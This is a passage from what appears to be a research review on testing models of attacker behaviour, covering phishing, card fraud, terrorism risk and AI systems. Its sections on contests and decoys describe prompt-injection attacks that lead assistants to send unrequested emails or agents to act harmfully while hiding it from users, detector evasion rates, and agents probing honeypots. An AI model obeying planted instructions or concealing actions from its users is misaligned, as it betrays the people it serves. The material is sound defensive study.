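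A larger study partly fills this gap. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-Based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) tested detectors on more than 450,000 real phishing sites and examined 6,000 failures by hand, so it didn't depend on one company's queue. It also found fairly simple tactics, such as removing the logo so that a detector can't tell which brand the page imitates, but it suggests that some phishers may design pages to attack the detector directly. Its collection, like any other, contains only sites that somebody had recognised as phishing.

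A phisher also has to fool a person. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people screenshots of 18 phishing pages from a company's queue and two genuine pages. Without mentioning phishing, they asked people to rate out of 5 how much they agreed that each screenshot showed a popular brand's page. The phishing pages averaged about 4, so most participants took them to be genuine. People who knew the brand were slightly easier to fool.

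The result doesn't describe the average page in the queue, because most pages there were poorly made and the researchers chose pages ranging from very easy to hard to spot. They also showed the most convincing pages first, so the fall in ratings towards the end could reflect worse pages, growing suspicion or both. Someone who agrees that a screenshot looks genuine also wouldn't necessarily type in a password.

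The study points to a common mistake in modelling phishers, which is to count every page that gets past the filter as a success. Suppose one design gets past the filter half the time and fools 10% of visitors, while another gets past 20% of the time and fools 60%. The first succeeds in 5% of attempts and the second in 12%. A modeller who looked only at the filter would expect phishers to prefer the first design, and might take their choice of the second as evidence that they choose badly.

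### What card fraudsters know

In a doctoral thesis on card fraud, Lunghi (2025) used real industrial data to build what the thesis describes as the first quantitative model of fraudsters in research on fraud detection. In the model, fraudsters' actions depend on what they may know, such as details of the stolen card and earlier payments made with it. An earlier paper by Lunghi, Paldino and colleagues (2023) treats fraud as a process that unfolds over time.

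Researchers can use transaction records to test what fraudsters know. If a cardholder's usual spending helps to predict the fraud on that card, the fraudster probably knew something about that spending. Otherwise, the fraudster either didn't know about it or didn't use it. Lunghi's model suggests that fraudsters have limited knowledge of it.

Standard attacks from adversarial machine learning did badly when Lunghi tried them on fraud detection, possibly because many were designed for images, where the attacker can see the whole input and change almost any part of it. A payment of €200 may be ordinary on one card and ten times the usual amount on another, and a fraudster who doesn't know the card's history can't tell which. Lunghi and colleagues also point out that an attacker can't reverse a decision to make a payment now. A modeller who took attackers' abilities from the image literature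 would therefore overestimate what card fraudsters can do.

Lunghi also used the fraudster model to generate artificial frauds for training filters, a common approach when real frauds are rare. This improved detection about as much as other leading methods of generating extra examples. Those methods don't model fraudsters' behaviour, so the result is only weak evidence that the fraudster model is right. A bank that only wants more training examples has no strong reason to prefer it.

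A fraudster with limited knowledge could still adapt. The thesis and a separate paper, *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), describe an attack that uses reinforcement learning. A program makes fraudulent payments and gradually learns from the results which kinds get through, without seeing inside the filter. In the paper's experiments on real and synthetic data, this was the most effective of the attacks tested. The experiments don't show that real fraudsters adapt this way.

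A bank could use its own records to test whether fraudsters learn from their attempts. If they do, a model that uses the results of a gang's earlier payments should predict the gang's next payment better than a baseline that uses only the overall mix of fraud. The bank would need a way to link cards to the same gang. It would also need to keep records of refused payments, because fraudsters would learn from those too.

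## Using experiments, competitions and decoys in place of attack records

A researcher who can't get fraud logs or patrol records can still test a model on behaviour from laboratory experiments with volunteers, competitions that offer prizes for attacking a system, or decoys that attract real criminals. Experiments and competitions produce complete records, including failed attempts, but the participants aren't criminals. The criminals who attack decoys are mostly those who scan the whole internet for easy targets.

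### Forecasting an adversary in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments on security often put volunteers in the attacker's place, as Nguyen and colleagues did. Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) instead tested people in the defender's place in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*. They compared adversarial risk analysis, which starts from what the adversary wants and believes, with asking people directly how likely the adversary was to act.

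In April 2019, 96 members of the public in Spain forecast what three well-known people would do in the next 30 days. The questions were whether Theresa May would call an election, whether Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a marijuana-based drink, and whether Rafael Nadal would play in a hard-court tournament. Part of the participants' pay depended on how good their forecasts were. For each question, they estimated:

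1. how likely the person was to act;
2. the lowest chance of success at which the person would act, *b*;
3. the chance of success if the person did act, *c*;
4. how likely the person was to act, for a second time.

Gomez and colleagues combined *b* and *c* into a forecast in four ways. The first, the strict rule, assumes a perfect optimiser, who is certain to act if *c* is greater than *b* and certain not to if it is smaller. The second is quantal response with λ = 1, which puts the probability of acting at *e*<sup>*c*</sup>/(*e*<sup>*c*</sup> + *e*<sup>*b*</sup>). The third is simpler and uses *c*/(*c* + *b*). The fourth follows adversarial risk analysis, treating both estimates as uncertain, more so for participants who said they knew little about the subject, and calculating the probability that the true value of *c* is greater than that of *b*.

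Suppose an analyst thinks a fraudster would try a new trick only if it had at least a 60% chance of working, and estimates that it has a 40% chance. The strict rule gives a 0% chance that the fraudster tries it, quantal response gives 45%, and the simple ratio gives 40%.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The strict rule did worse than direct forecasts because it scores 1 whenever it is wrong. The other three did better than direct forecasts, with little difference between them. About 70% of participants didn't change their direct forecast when asked again, but those who did improved their score by 0.05 on average.

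Even so, about half of the combined forecasts scored worse than 0.25. The best result, 0.194, came from averaging the combined forecasts of participants whose answers were consistent on all three questions. Averaging tends to improve forecasts anyway, so this result doesn't show how much selecting consistent participants helped.

Some of the gain may not come from thinking about the adversary. The quantal rule can only produce forecasts between 27% and 73%, so its worst possible score is 0.53, whereas a participant who gives an 80% chance to something that doesn't happen scores 0.64. Gomez and colleagues found that the combined forecasts helped the worst forecasters and harmed the best, which is what pulling everyone towards 50% would do. Anyone repeating the experiment should pull the direct forecasts towards 50% by a similar amount and see whether splitting the question still does better.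 They would also need more events, since all 288 sets of answers concerned the same three.

Another problem with using the method on criminals is that the third task asked how likely success really was, but people act on how likely they think it is. Theresa May had access to the same polls as everyone else, but a fraudster guessing at a hidden threshold may be badly wrong about his chances, so an analyst should ask what he believes they are.

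### Counting queries in a phishing contest

In the 2021 MLSEC anti-phishing contest, competitors tried to get phishing pages past a detector without seeing how it worked, using as few queries as possible. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at two of the leading teams, both of which relied only on their own expertise. The winners used 320 queries but were the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first.

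The third-placed team used nearly twice as many queries as the winners, but its attack may still have been cheaper once working time is counted. Suppose, with invented prices, that a query costs €0.05 and an hour of skilled work costs €50. The extra 288 queries then cost €14.40, the same as about 17 minutes of work. If the winners worked more than 17 minutes longer than the third-placed team, their attack cost more. The order of submission doesn't show how long each team worked, because a team that submits late may have started late.

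The contest's rules also gave teams a reason to save queries. A real phisher would have that reason only if queries were expensive or likely to give him away, so a modeller can't use the counts of 320 or 608 to predict how often real phishers will probe a filter. Organisers could make the results more useful by asking teams to record their working hours. Other convenient counts have the same weakness, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges about counting the bytes an attacker changes in a file.

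### Contests on hostile instructions

Several large contests have invited the public to plant instructions that an AI assistant will mistake for its user's. The contest described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) is probably the most useful for studying attackers, because all its data is public.

Participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant. To succeed, an email had to reach the assistant, get past any detector, and make the assistant send a particular message that its user hadn't asked for. The first round ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and had 40 levels, each with its own combination of mailbox, language model and defence. The organisers then strengthened the defences and ran a second round in March and April 2025.

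*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a bigger contest from the same spring, with 22 models and $171,800 in prizes. Participants tried to make AI agents break their operators' rules, both by planting instructions and by talking to the agents directly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest with 13 models and $40,000 in prizes. In that contest, an attack had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user.

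| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Share that succeeded | Attacks made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelnabi and colleagues | 839 | 461,640 | Under 1% | All |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | About 3% | A few examples |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | About 272,000 | About 3% | 95 |

The success rates can't be compared across contests, because each contest defined success differently. They also don't estimate how often real attacks succeed. Dziemian and colleagues let participants read the whole conversation that preceded the attack and told them exactly which action to aim for. They describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single attempt, and say the results don't measure how often attacks happen.

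A large number of attacks can also come from only a few people. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios. The largest group had 63 attacks and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios, but all 63 came from one participant. A modeller who treated them as 63 independent choices would greatly overestimate how popular that approach was.

Participants in that contest couldn't see which model they were attacking, and the website assigned their first one roughly at random. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it means participants couldn't choose a model for its weaker safeguards, as Zhipu did. In the email contest, teams knew the model and the defence at each level and chose which levels to work on. The released records include a team number and a time for every submission, so a modeller could test whether quantal response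 predicts which level a team tries next.

The same records can be used to study how attackers adapt, since the defence changed between rounds. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the original detectors on the attacks from both rounds that had made the assistant send an email. A text classifier caught 60% of these attacks from the first round but only 43% from the second. A detector based on the language model's internal activity caught 76% from the first round and 90% from the second. Attackers seem to have become better at evading the first kind of detector but easier for the second kind to catch.

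This is some of the best public evidence of how attacks change after a defence does, though not all of the change was the attackers' choice. In the second round, the organisers blocked close copies of earlier attacks, which forced participants to find new ones. They also changed several defences at once, and 218 new people joined. A contest that changed one defence at a time, for a random half of the teams, would show much more clearly how attackers respond to each change.

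Contest data go out of date as models improve. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe had run several more times by August 2026. The report also describes a three-week bug bounty in which the public attacks the software companies use to run their agents. Researchers can also replay old attacks on new models. When Abdelnabi and colleagues did this, about 23% of the attacks worked on GPT-5, which was released after the contest. But a replayed attack doesn't change when it fails, so replaying tests the model more than it tests any theory about attackers.

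### Decoys for AI services

A decoy, or honeypot, is a system put online to attract attackers and record what they do. It has no real users, so every visitor is at least a little suspicious. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) built decoys that imitate Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computers. They ran two in a commercial data centre and two on a university network. At each site, one decoy gave fixed answers, while the other kept track of a visitor's earlier requests and could answer simple questions.

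Over 84 days in the summer of 2026, the four decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. About 79% of the requests were only for information about the service or its models, which harmless scanners also request. Many others were trivial questions, such as what 7 times 8 is, probably sent to check that a model was answering. Forty-five addresses made 3,832 requests to download models, and a small number of visitors tried to read private files or install programs that mine cryptocurrency.

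GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, got a similar result with decoys of the servers that connect AI agents to outside tools. Visitors found every decoy within days, but none tried an attack specific to that kind of server. A new AI service apparently gets much the same background scanning as anything else online.

The number of requests is a poor measure of the number of attackers. The simpler decoys received 203,303 requests and the more responsive ones received 87,584, yet about 1,800 addresses visited each type. A single address sent 63,690 requests to one decoy, more than a fifth of the total for all four decoys. Counting addresses is better, but one attacker can use hundreds of addresses.

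Decoys can't provide the attack rate *p* for the break-even formula either, because they have no honest traffic to compare the attacks with. They can record how many addresses attempt a certain attack per month, and a company with a similar service could divide that number by its own monthly traffic to get a rough estimate of *p*. It would have to assume that attackers find its service as attractive as the decoy.

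Decoys are most valuable as experiments, because their owner can vary the defence. Someone with 20 decoys can put a stricter defence on ten chosen at random and compare the results. Elzer and colleagues came close to this by running two versions at each site. Among addresses that visited the more responsive decoys, 69% made more than one request, compared with 63% for the simpler ones. This suggests that some visitors, or their software, react to the answers they get. The evidence is fairly weak, because there were only two decoys of each type and many of the addresses may belong to the same few operators.

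Anyone can repeat the study cheaply. The decoys don't contain a language model, and Elzer and colleagues have released the code and the data, with visitors' identities disguised.

### Telling scripts, people and AI agents apart

An adversary model for a decoy's visitors has to start with whether they are scripts, people or AI agents, because a script repeats the same steps whatever it finds, while a person or an AI agent can change course. To test for this, Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, set up decoy servers at ten addresses and planted instructions in the text that visitors see, such as a request to enter an unusual command.

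A simple script can't understand the request, so a visitor who complies is either a person or an AI agent. Reply time helps tell the two apart. In the researchers' own trials, AI agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, whereas a person needs several seconds to read and type.

In about three months up to January 2025, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts and only eight visitors that might have been AI agents. At least one was probably a person, because the gaps between that visitor's commands were often longer than ten seconds. The test can also miss AI agents. An agent that ignores the planted instructions looks like a script, since most scripts also reply in under 1.7 seconds. If agents followed the instructions half the time, the true number of agents would have been about twice as high.

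The count is also nearly two years old, and AI agents have since carried out much of the work in the break-ins that Anthropic reported. Repeating the test today would be harder because, as Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) explain in *Say Shibboleth*, agents have become better at noticing and rejecting planted instructions. Their decoy instead offers something that looks valuable, such as fake passwords, but first requires the visitor to name its model and write a short text. An agent trying to get the passwords has a reason to comply, and the text can help identify its model because different models write differently.

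In laboratory tests, the method identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, and the software running it out of four possibilities 92% of the time. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the names became useless, but the models could still be identified to some extent from their writing. The writing test finds the closest match among known models, so it can't identify a model it has no samples from. Identifying the model also doesn't identify the attacker, because thousands of people may use the same one.

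Attackers can learn to recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an AI agent identified decoys 97% of the time when its instructions described the signs to look for, and 19% of the time when they didn't. If equal numbers of agents with and without those instructions visited a decoy, and each left if it recognised the decoy, agents with the instructions would make up less than 4% of those that stayed. A modeller who studied the longest and most detailed recordings would therefore learn almost entirely about agents that hadn't been told the signs.

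*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that a fixed script may keep attacking a decoy, whereas an AI agent can decide that the target isn't worth more effort. For now, many agents don't seem this careful. Chee (2026) reports in *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* that AI models often fell for decoys in research by two security companies, Horizon3 and Ensign InfoSecurity.

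### A checklist for carrying results over to real attackers

Before using any of this evidence to model real attackers, the modeller should compare the two situations on six points. The last column lists the errors that seem most likely.

| Point | What to compare | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | What a success earns and what a failure costs | Small prizes attract less effort than a large theft would, and a leaderboard can reward clever attacks over profitable ones |
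| Skill | Experience and tools, and how many people produced most of the data | Members of the public make attackers look careless, and contest winners make them look expert |
| Legal risk | Whether anyone could catch and punish the attacker | People with permission attack more often and more openly |
| Time | How long attackers have to prepare and to learn from failures | A contest of a few weeks misses attacks that take months to prepare |
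| Knowledge of the target | What the organisers reveal and what an outsider could find out | Attacks succeed more often when participants know the defence |
| Freedom to walk away | What another attempt costs, and whether easier targets are available | Free attempts keep people going after a real attacker would have left |

Researchers can measure some of these errors, as Nguyen and colleagues did for skill by testing their model on both online workers and intelligence experts. Others partly cancel out, but a modeller can't rely on this. For example, a contest may overstate attackers' success because participants know the defence and understate it because the prize is small, but the two errors need not be equal.

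The email contest shows how much the freedom to give up can matter. Participants faced no penalty for failed attempts. At the level where they had to extract a figure from another email, 60% of the teams that tried eventually beat the text classifier, but only 32% beat a second language model that read each email and flagged hidden instructions. A defender who relied on these rates would conclude that the second model stops about half of the attackers who would beat the classifier, and might decide it isn't worth the extra expense.

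But the successful teams needed very different numbers of attempts. On average, they failed 55 times before beating the classifier and 535 times before beating the second model. Now suppose that a real attacker gives up after 20 attempts, perhaps because the email provider keeps closing his accounts. If a team that could eventually succeed had the same chance on every attempt, about 30% of such teams would beat the classifier within 20 attempts, and about 4% would beat the second model. Including the teams that never succeeded, the figures are:

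| Defence | Success with unlimited attempts | Success within 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 18% |
| Second language model | 32% | 1.2% |

If attackers give up after 20 attempts, the second model therefore stops more than nine in ten of those who would beat the classifier. The contest's success rates overstate the danger under both defences, but far more under the better one, so they understate its value.

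The figures for 20 attempts are rough because the 60% and 32% are for one of the contest's two language models, while the average numbers of failures cover both. Some teams also needed thousands of attempts, so others must have succeeded in far fewer than the average. A researcher can avoid these assumptions by using the released records to count how many teams had succeeded by their twentieth attempt.

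The right limit on attempts depends on the attacker. If an AI agent can write and send attempts for almost nothing, and nobody closes its accounts, the figures for unlimited attempts may be more realistic. Even the released records can't show what teams would have done with only 20 attempts, since they might have prepared each one more carefully. The organisers of a future contest could test this by limiting a random half of the teams to 20.

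## Checking a model when no attacks have been observed

Researchers cannot run a contest in which the public releases a real pathogen, and a decoy is unlikely to attract anyone who plans to release one. Analysts of terrorism with weapons of mass destruction therefore had to check adversary models without any attacks to compare them with. In April 2016 the journal *Risk Analysis* published a special issue on the problem. Few if any such models had been validated by then, but the issue's editors, Zhuang and colleagues, pointed out that some organisations require validation before they will use a model. *Validating Models of Adversary Behavior*, from CREATE, a US research centre on terrorism risk, reports that participants at a 2015 conference on the subject agreed that validation was often not feasible.

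### Testing the advice

In the special issue, Lathrop and Ezell proposed testing how well a model informs decision-makers. Their later chapter, *Validating terrorism risk assessment models*, explains why. Modellers compare results with observed events to learn whether they can trust the model to guide decisions. If there are no events, they should look for other ways to find out.

Lathrop and Ezell require validation to rest on cues from the observable world and to focus on what people can do to change that world. They therefore concentrate on the real process that generates the risk and on making the best use of the available data.

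They had worked with nine models of terrorism risk and found three common problems in the use of data. The first was bias in how confident experts were. The second was a failure to cross-reference experts. A chemist may say that a trained team could make a nerve agent in a month, while someone who studies the group knows that it has no trained team. An analyst who never combines the two answers will overestimate the threat. The third was the initiation rate, meaning how often attackers start an attempt.

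Their four tests ask whether a model covers:

- how an attack comes to be started;
- the sequence of events by which it unfolds;
- scenarios that nobody anticipated;
- alternative causal chains.

A model in which terrorists always grow their own pathogen would fail the last test, because they might steal one instead. A modeller can't list unanticipated scenarios, but can reserve some probability for them and check whether the recommended defence still works.

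### Whether this makes validation too easy

A model can pass all four tests and still be badly wrong, because the tests check what it covers, not whether its figures are right. It can also be useful without describing attackers accurately. For example, a clear diagram may help agencies agree on a budget even if no terrorist would behave as it shows.

This objection applies more strongly to the later version of the proposal. *A systems approach to risk analysis validation for risk management* (2017), also by Lathrop and Ezell, sets sixteen tests, which cover an analysis from its inputs to the measures people carry out. Carrying out a measure requires trust and acceptance, but people can trust a bad model. Lathrop had seen something similar in a 1983 study with Joanne Linnerooth, which compared three risk assessments of a proposed gas terminal in California. According to the summary in the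 Society for Risk Analysis' *Relevant Scientific Literature* (2019), they found that an assessment's effectiveness depended on how persuasively analysts presented it as well as on its rigour.

JASON's *Rare Events* (2009), a report by independent scientists for the US Department of Defense, had already taken a much stricter line, holding that nobody can validate a predictive model of events that have never happened and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon". JASON also thought it misguided to relax the usual scientific standards because the threat was urgent, as some people had urged the government to do. JASON argued that the threat would last a long time and that research would progress only if others could test each small step.

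The best reply to the objection is that good advice still depends on what attackers would do, so a model can't pass a fair test of its advice just because its users like it. Testing the advice only reduces how accurate the model has to be. In the fraud example, the fixed-mix forecast and the quantal model give the same advice unless the tighter rule turns away many honest customers. When they disagree, only evidence about fraudsters can show which advice is good. Lathrop and Ezell's condition about observable cues also supports this, though it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

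JASON also accepted that some models are useful without making predictions, because they help experts see a problem more clearly. It would judge these "insight models" partly by whether experts find them helpful, but a model that only reassured its users would fail. It also asked whether experts make decisions just as well without the model, and whether the model can produce surprising results or its assumptions guarantee the expected one. Finally, it asked whether experts use the model to make new decisions or only to explain events afterwards.

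For predictions, JASON recommended working on smaller pieces of the problem that researchers can test. Even if nobody has attacked a city with a pathogen, there may be records of how long trained people take to grow it and how often guards notice a theft. If a model's estimate for a step is two weeks but skilled laboratories take six months, researchers can tell that the model is wrong without waiting for an attack.

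Another approach is to estimate the frequency of large attacks from smaller ones, as seismologists do with earthquakes. Suppose 1,000 recorded attacks killed at least 10 people and 40 killed at least 100. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes attacks 25 times rarer, the same period should include one or two attacks that kill at least 1,000. JASON warned that such a calculation could greatly underestimate a type of attack missing from the records, such as one with a nuclear weapon. The calculation also doesn't include a defender, so it can't show how attackers would respond to a new defence.

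### Guikema's conditions and the fraud filter

Seth Guikema, one of the special issue's editors, had earlier proposed four conditions an adversary model must meet to be worth using, in *Modeling Intelligent Adversaries for Terrorism Risk Assessment* (2012): as much behavioural accuracy as possible, calculations quick enough to support decisions, explicit treatment of uncertainty, and some way to gain confidence in the model.

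The first two conditions can conflict. Suppose a bank wants to compare 100 fraud filters using adversarial risk analysis. It draws 10,000 possible fraudsters for each filter, and each fraudster can alter any of 20 yes-or-no features of a payment. Checking every combination of changes takes about a trillion calculations, or 12 days at a million per second, which is too slow for a bank that refits its filter every week. If the bank assumes that fraudsters alter at most three features, the work takes 23 minutes. The bank should check how many features fraudsters altered in past cases before relying on that limit.

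To meet the condition on uncertainty, the bank would replace single figures with ranges, both for λ (how reliably fraudsters choose the best option) and for amounts such as the €180 a fraudster expects to take from one large payment. The quantal model meets the last condition fairly well, because the bank can try the tighter rule on a few cards and compare the resulting mix of fraud with the forecast. If the model predicted only that fraudsters "will adapt", the bank would have almost nothing to check.

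The four conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a model that meets all of them can still be wrong. They are most useful for rejecting a model early.

### Which assumptions about rationality fit

Whether a model meets Guikema's condition on accuracy depends partly on what analysts know about attackers. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller compared the usual assumptions in counterterrorism models with research on terrorists and on decision-making in general.

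| Assumption | Fit with the evidence | Change they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers respond to incentives | Good: they weigh costs and risks, and move quickly when a target becomes better protected | Make a type of attack less attractive as security against it improves |
| Attackers pursue political or economic goals | Partial: they also want revenge, attention and the survival of their group | Add these goals to the model |
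| Attackers' goals stay the same | Poor: events, new leaders and emotions change them | Let the weight on each goal vary over time |
| Attackers judge their chances accurately | Doubtful, though there is no direct evidence from terrorists | Assume that angry attackers are too optimistic and frightened ones too pessimistic |

Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller cite research on terrorists' goals in which members of terrorist groups were ten times more likely to have joined for social bonds than for ideology. This could explain why some groups reject peace offers that would give them much of what they say they want. A model that counts only deaths would understate the appeal of the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people but cost about $1 billion.

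The best-supported assumption about terrorists is that they react to defences, which is what makes them strategic. The evidence for this is better than the evidence for any detailed account of what they want. A defender could reasonably include a reaction in the model while remaining very unsure of the attacker's goals.

Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller acknowledge that their evidence is mostly indirect and that nobody knows whether more realistic models predict better. The changes they suggest would also let an analyst explain almost any attack afterwards by adjusting the attacker's anger, fear, patience and social needs, so it is especially important to fix these settings before the test.

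Researchers can sometimes check a model of a group's goals by asking its members. John and Rosoff (2014), in *Validation of Proxy Random Utility Models for Adaptive Adversaries*, did this with two animal-rights groups that use civil disobedience. For each group, a research assistant modeled its goals from its publications and websites, without contacting any members. The researchers then interviewed one member of each group.

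For the first group, the assistant's and the member's scores for four types of campaign had a correlation of 0.81. For the second group, the correlation was 0.58 across seven campaigns, and both models gave the same campaign the highest score. However, unrelated scores for four options would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.81, in either direction, about one time in five. For the second group, agreement was more likely because the member used the assistant's list of goals and its estimates of what each campaign would achieve.

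The disagreements are more informative. Both members put much more weight on media attention than the assistants did (41% versus 18% in the first group). John and Rosoff suspect that political groups seldom advertise that they want media attention.

An error of that size can lead an analyst who relies on the group's publications to expect the wrong attack. Suppose an attack on an undefended port scores 10 for damage and 2 for publicity, and one on a rail depot scores 6 and 9. If publicity has a weight of 18% and damage has the rest, the port scores higher overall, by 8.6 to 6.5. If publicity has a weight of 41%, the depot scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.7.

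### Checks that need no attacks

A modeller who can't interview the attackers can still take these steps:

1. Write down the decision, every assumption behind it and the range of values that the evidence allows for each.
2. Change the assumptions one at a time and then together, and note when the best decision changes.
3. Ask experts who supplied none of the inputs what they expect attackers to do, before showing them the model's output.
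4. Give red teams the same situation and compare their plans with the model's predictions.

The second step can settle some decisions without any further evidence. The bank knows that it loses €256 per stolen card under its old rule. The saving from the tighter rule depends on how fraudsters respond:

| Response to the tighter rule | Loss per stolen card | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters keep their old habits | €131 | €125 |
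| They choose at random (λ = 0) | €133 | €123 |
| They choose as before (λ = 1) | €146 | €110 |
| They choose more reliably (λ = 2) | €157 | €99 |
| They always find the best option | €180 | €76 |

If the rule costs less than €76 per stolen card in lost business, the bank should adopt it whichever of the three known options fraudsters choose. At €90, it should adopt the rule unless λ is above about 3, which would mean that about 80% of fraudsters choose the single large payment. The bank then has to investigate only whether that many do, which is a much narrower question than how fraudsters think.

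Changing one assumption at a time can miss a combination that changes the decision. Suppose the new rule costs €70, and fraudsters might respond by inventing a trick worth €200 per card. If they always find the best of the three known options, the rule is worthwhile because it saves €76. If they invent the trick but choose with λ = 1, it saves about €90. But if they invent the trick and always choose the best option, the rule saves only €56, less than it costs, and the bank should keep the old rule.

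Modellers can use published lists of attackers' responses to find assumptions they have overlooked. According to *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures* (Jackson, Frelinger and colleagues, 2018), attackers can respond to a new defence by changing their tactics or target, hiding from the defence, avoiding it, attacking it directly or putting up with its effects. A model in which fraudsters only choose between payment sizes, for example, assumes that they can't bribe someone on the bank's review team.

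*Using plural modeling for predicting decisions made by adaptive adversaries* (Buede, Mahoney and colleagues, 2012) adds uncertainty about who the attacker is, what they know, what would prompt them to attack and how realistically they judge their chances of success. The paper recommends running several models of how attackers decide and combining the predictions. For this check, it also helps to keep the predictions separate, because an average can hide that two models point to opposite defences.

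*Estimating Conditional Probabilities of Terrorist Attacks* (Levine, 2012) proposes turning uncertainty about the attacker's priorities into probabilities of attack. In the example of the port and the depot, the attacker prefers the port if the weight on publicity is below about 36%. If every weight between 18% and 41% is equally likely, the chance of an attack on the port is about 80%. The modeller can then widen the range of weights and see whether the recommended defence changes.

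Sometimes the range is so wide that the check shows only how little anyone knows. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, found expert estimates of the annual chance of a nuclear terrorist attack that ran from one in three billion to more than one in two. Suppose a programme costs $50 million a year and would halve the $10 billion loss from an attack. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the annual chance of an attack is above 1%. That benefit is less than $2 a year at the lowest estimate and more than $2.5 billion at the highest. Downes and Hobbs conclude that such numbers are misleading, and that models are more useful for showing where experts disagree and what to research next.

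### Asking experts before they see the output

Experts' agreement with a model is poor evidence for it if they have already seen its forecast or supplied its inputs. Those who have seen the forecast may shift their own estimates towards it, and those who supplied the inputs will find the output plausible. In the dispute over the US bioterrorism assessment, for example, asking the intelligence analysts who supplied the inputs to confirm the rankings would have tested little more than their consistency.

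Experts should therefore answer separately and in writing, and say what they think the attacker would do under each defence and why. The reasons can matter more than the forecast because they may include facts the modeller can check, such as that the group lost its only chemist last year. Someone familiar with both modelling and terrorist psychology should probably write the questions. According to the Society for Risk Analysis, Lathrop and the psychiatrist Jerrold Post found that specialists in each field often failed to understand what the other could contribute.

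Experts can also be wrong together. A document from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) quotes a thesis on a 2005 survey in which leading US specialists put the chance of an attack with a weapon of mass destruction as high as 50% over five years. Five years without an attack wouldn't refute that estimate. Even if the chance were 50% in every five-year period, there would be a one-in-eight chance of three periods in a row without an attack.

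A quicker check is to ask experts questions with known answers. CREATE's *Calibration of Expert Judgments in Counterterrorism Risk Assessment* describes a project, led by Vicki Bier, that took such questions from terrorism databases and gave more weight to experts who answered them well. These questions can expose overconfidence. But someone who knows how many bombings took place last year may be no better than others at predicting how bombers would respond to a new scanner.

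JASON asked whether experts do as well without the model. An agency could test this by asking its experts to predict the attackers' choices in disguised past cases and giving the model to a random half of them. If that half did no better than the rest, the agency would have little reason to use the model for new threats.

### Red teams as a check on the model

A red team can test a defence that no real attacker has met, but it is hard to know whether the team behaves as a real attacker would. *Red Team Methodology*, from a programme at Sandia National Laboratories, raises this problem and adds that red teams learn from each exercise, so a second test of the same defence may give a different result. A University at Albany review of red-team practice found wide agreement that members should avoid assuming the adversary thinks as they do, but found no direct tests of that advice. Other common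 recommendations, such as independence and a diverse team, also lacked empirical validation.

In *DESSRT*, Behlendorf and Ackerman (2023) tried to turn red teaming into a repeatable experiment. They asked 143 university students to spend eight hours planning a simulated attack on aviation. Each student played one of three randomly assigned adversaries based on historical cases. After making a plan, each student received one of three randomly assigned pieces of information about airport CT scanners and could then change the plan.

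Of the students, 53% changed at least one part of their tactics, but only 27 (19%) changed their target. Of those 27, 18 said the information about scanners had some effect. The three adversaries differed significantly in how they evaded security, but not in their choice of weapons or explosives. They were about equally likely to change tactics.

A model that treats adaptation only as a change of target would have missed most of the adaptation in this exercise. The result also counts against the assumption that nearly everyone moves to another target when security improves, at least for students in a role-play. It is much weaker evidence about terrorists, who might have spent months preparing for one target. Asking the students about changes may also have prompted some of those changes. Behlendorf and Ackerman say the method doesn't replace historical data where such data exist.

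The same researchers, with Jun Zhuang, lead the red-teaming project at CAOE, the centre at Arizona State University. CAOE's *Validating Adaptive Behavior Models of Adversaries for Risk Assessment* sets out a plan to compare several kinds of red team with a game-theoretic model and with historical attacks. This comparison would show whether red teams are a good substitute for attack records. CAOE credits the project with a new validation method and guidance for the Transportation Security Administration, but reports no results from the comparison. For now, the main evidence for using red teams to validate a model is the student experiment.

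Red teams for AI systems may be even less suitable. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) describes computer security red teams as trying to imitate realistic adversaries, and AI red teaming as a newer practice. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that AI red teaming has narrowed to finding flaws in individual models. A list of prompts that make a chatbot misbehave doesn't show which ones a criminal would bother to use. AI agents can now do some red teaming and repeat it cheaply, but in May 2026 Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reported that nobody had formally compared them with expert human operators.

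### Which checks can refute a model

A check can refute a model only if the model rules something out. If a red team finds a workable attack that the model omits, the model's list of options is incomplete, even if the red team thinks nothing like a terrorist. The red team's preference for one listed attack over another is much weaker evidence against the model, because real attackers may have different preferences.

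| Check | Result that would refute part of the model | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing small steps | A step takes far longer or fails far more often than the model assumes | Whether anyone will attempt the attack |
| Interviewing members of the group | Members have an important goal that the model leaves out | Whether other members agree, and whether they answered honestly |
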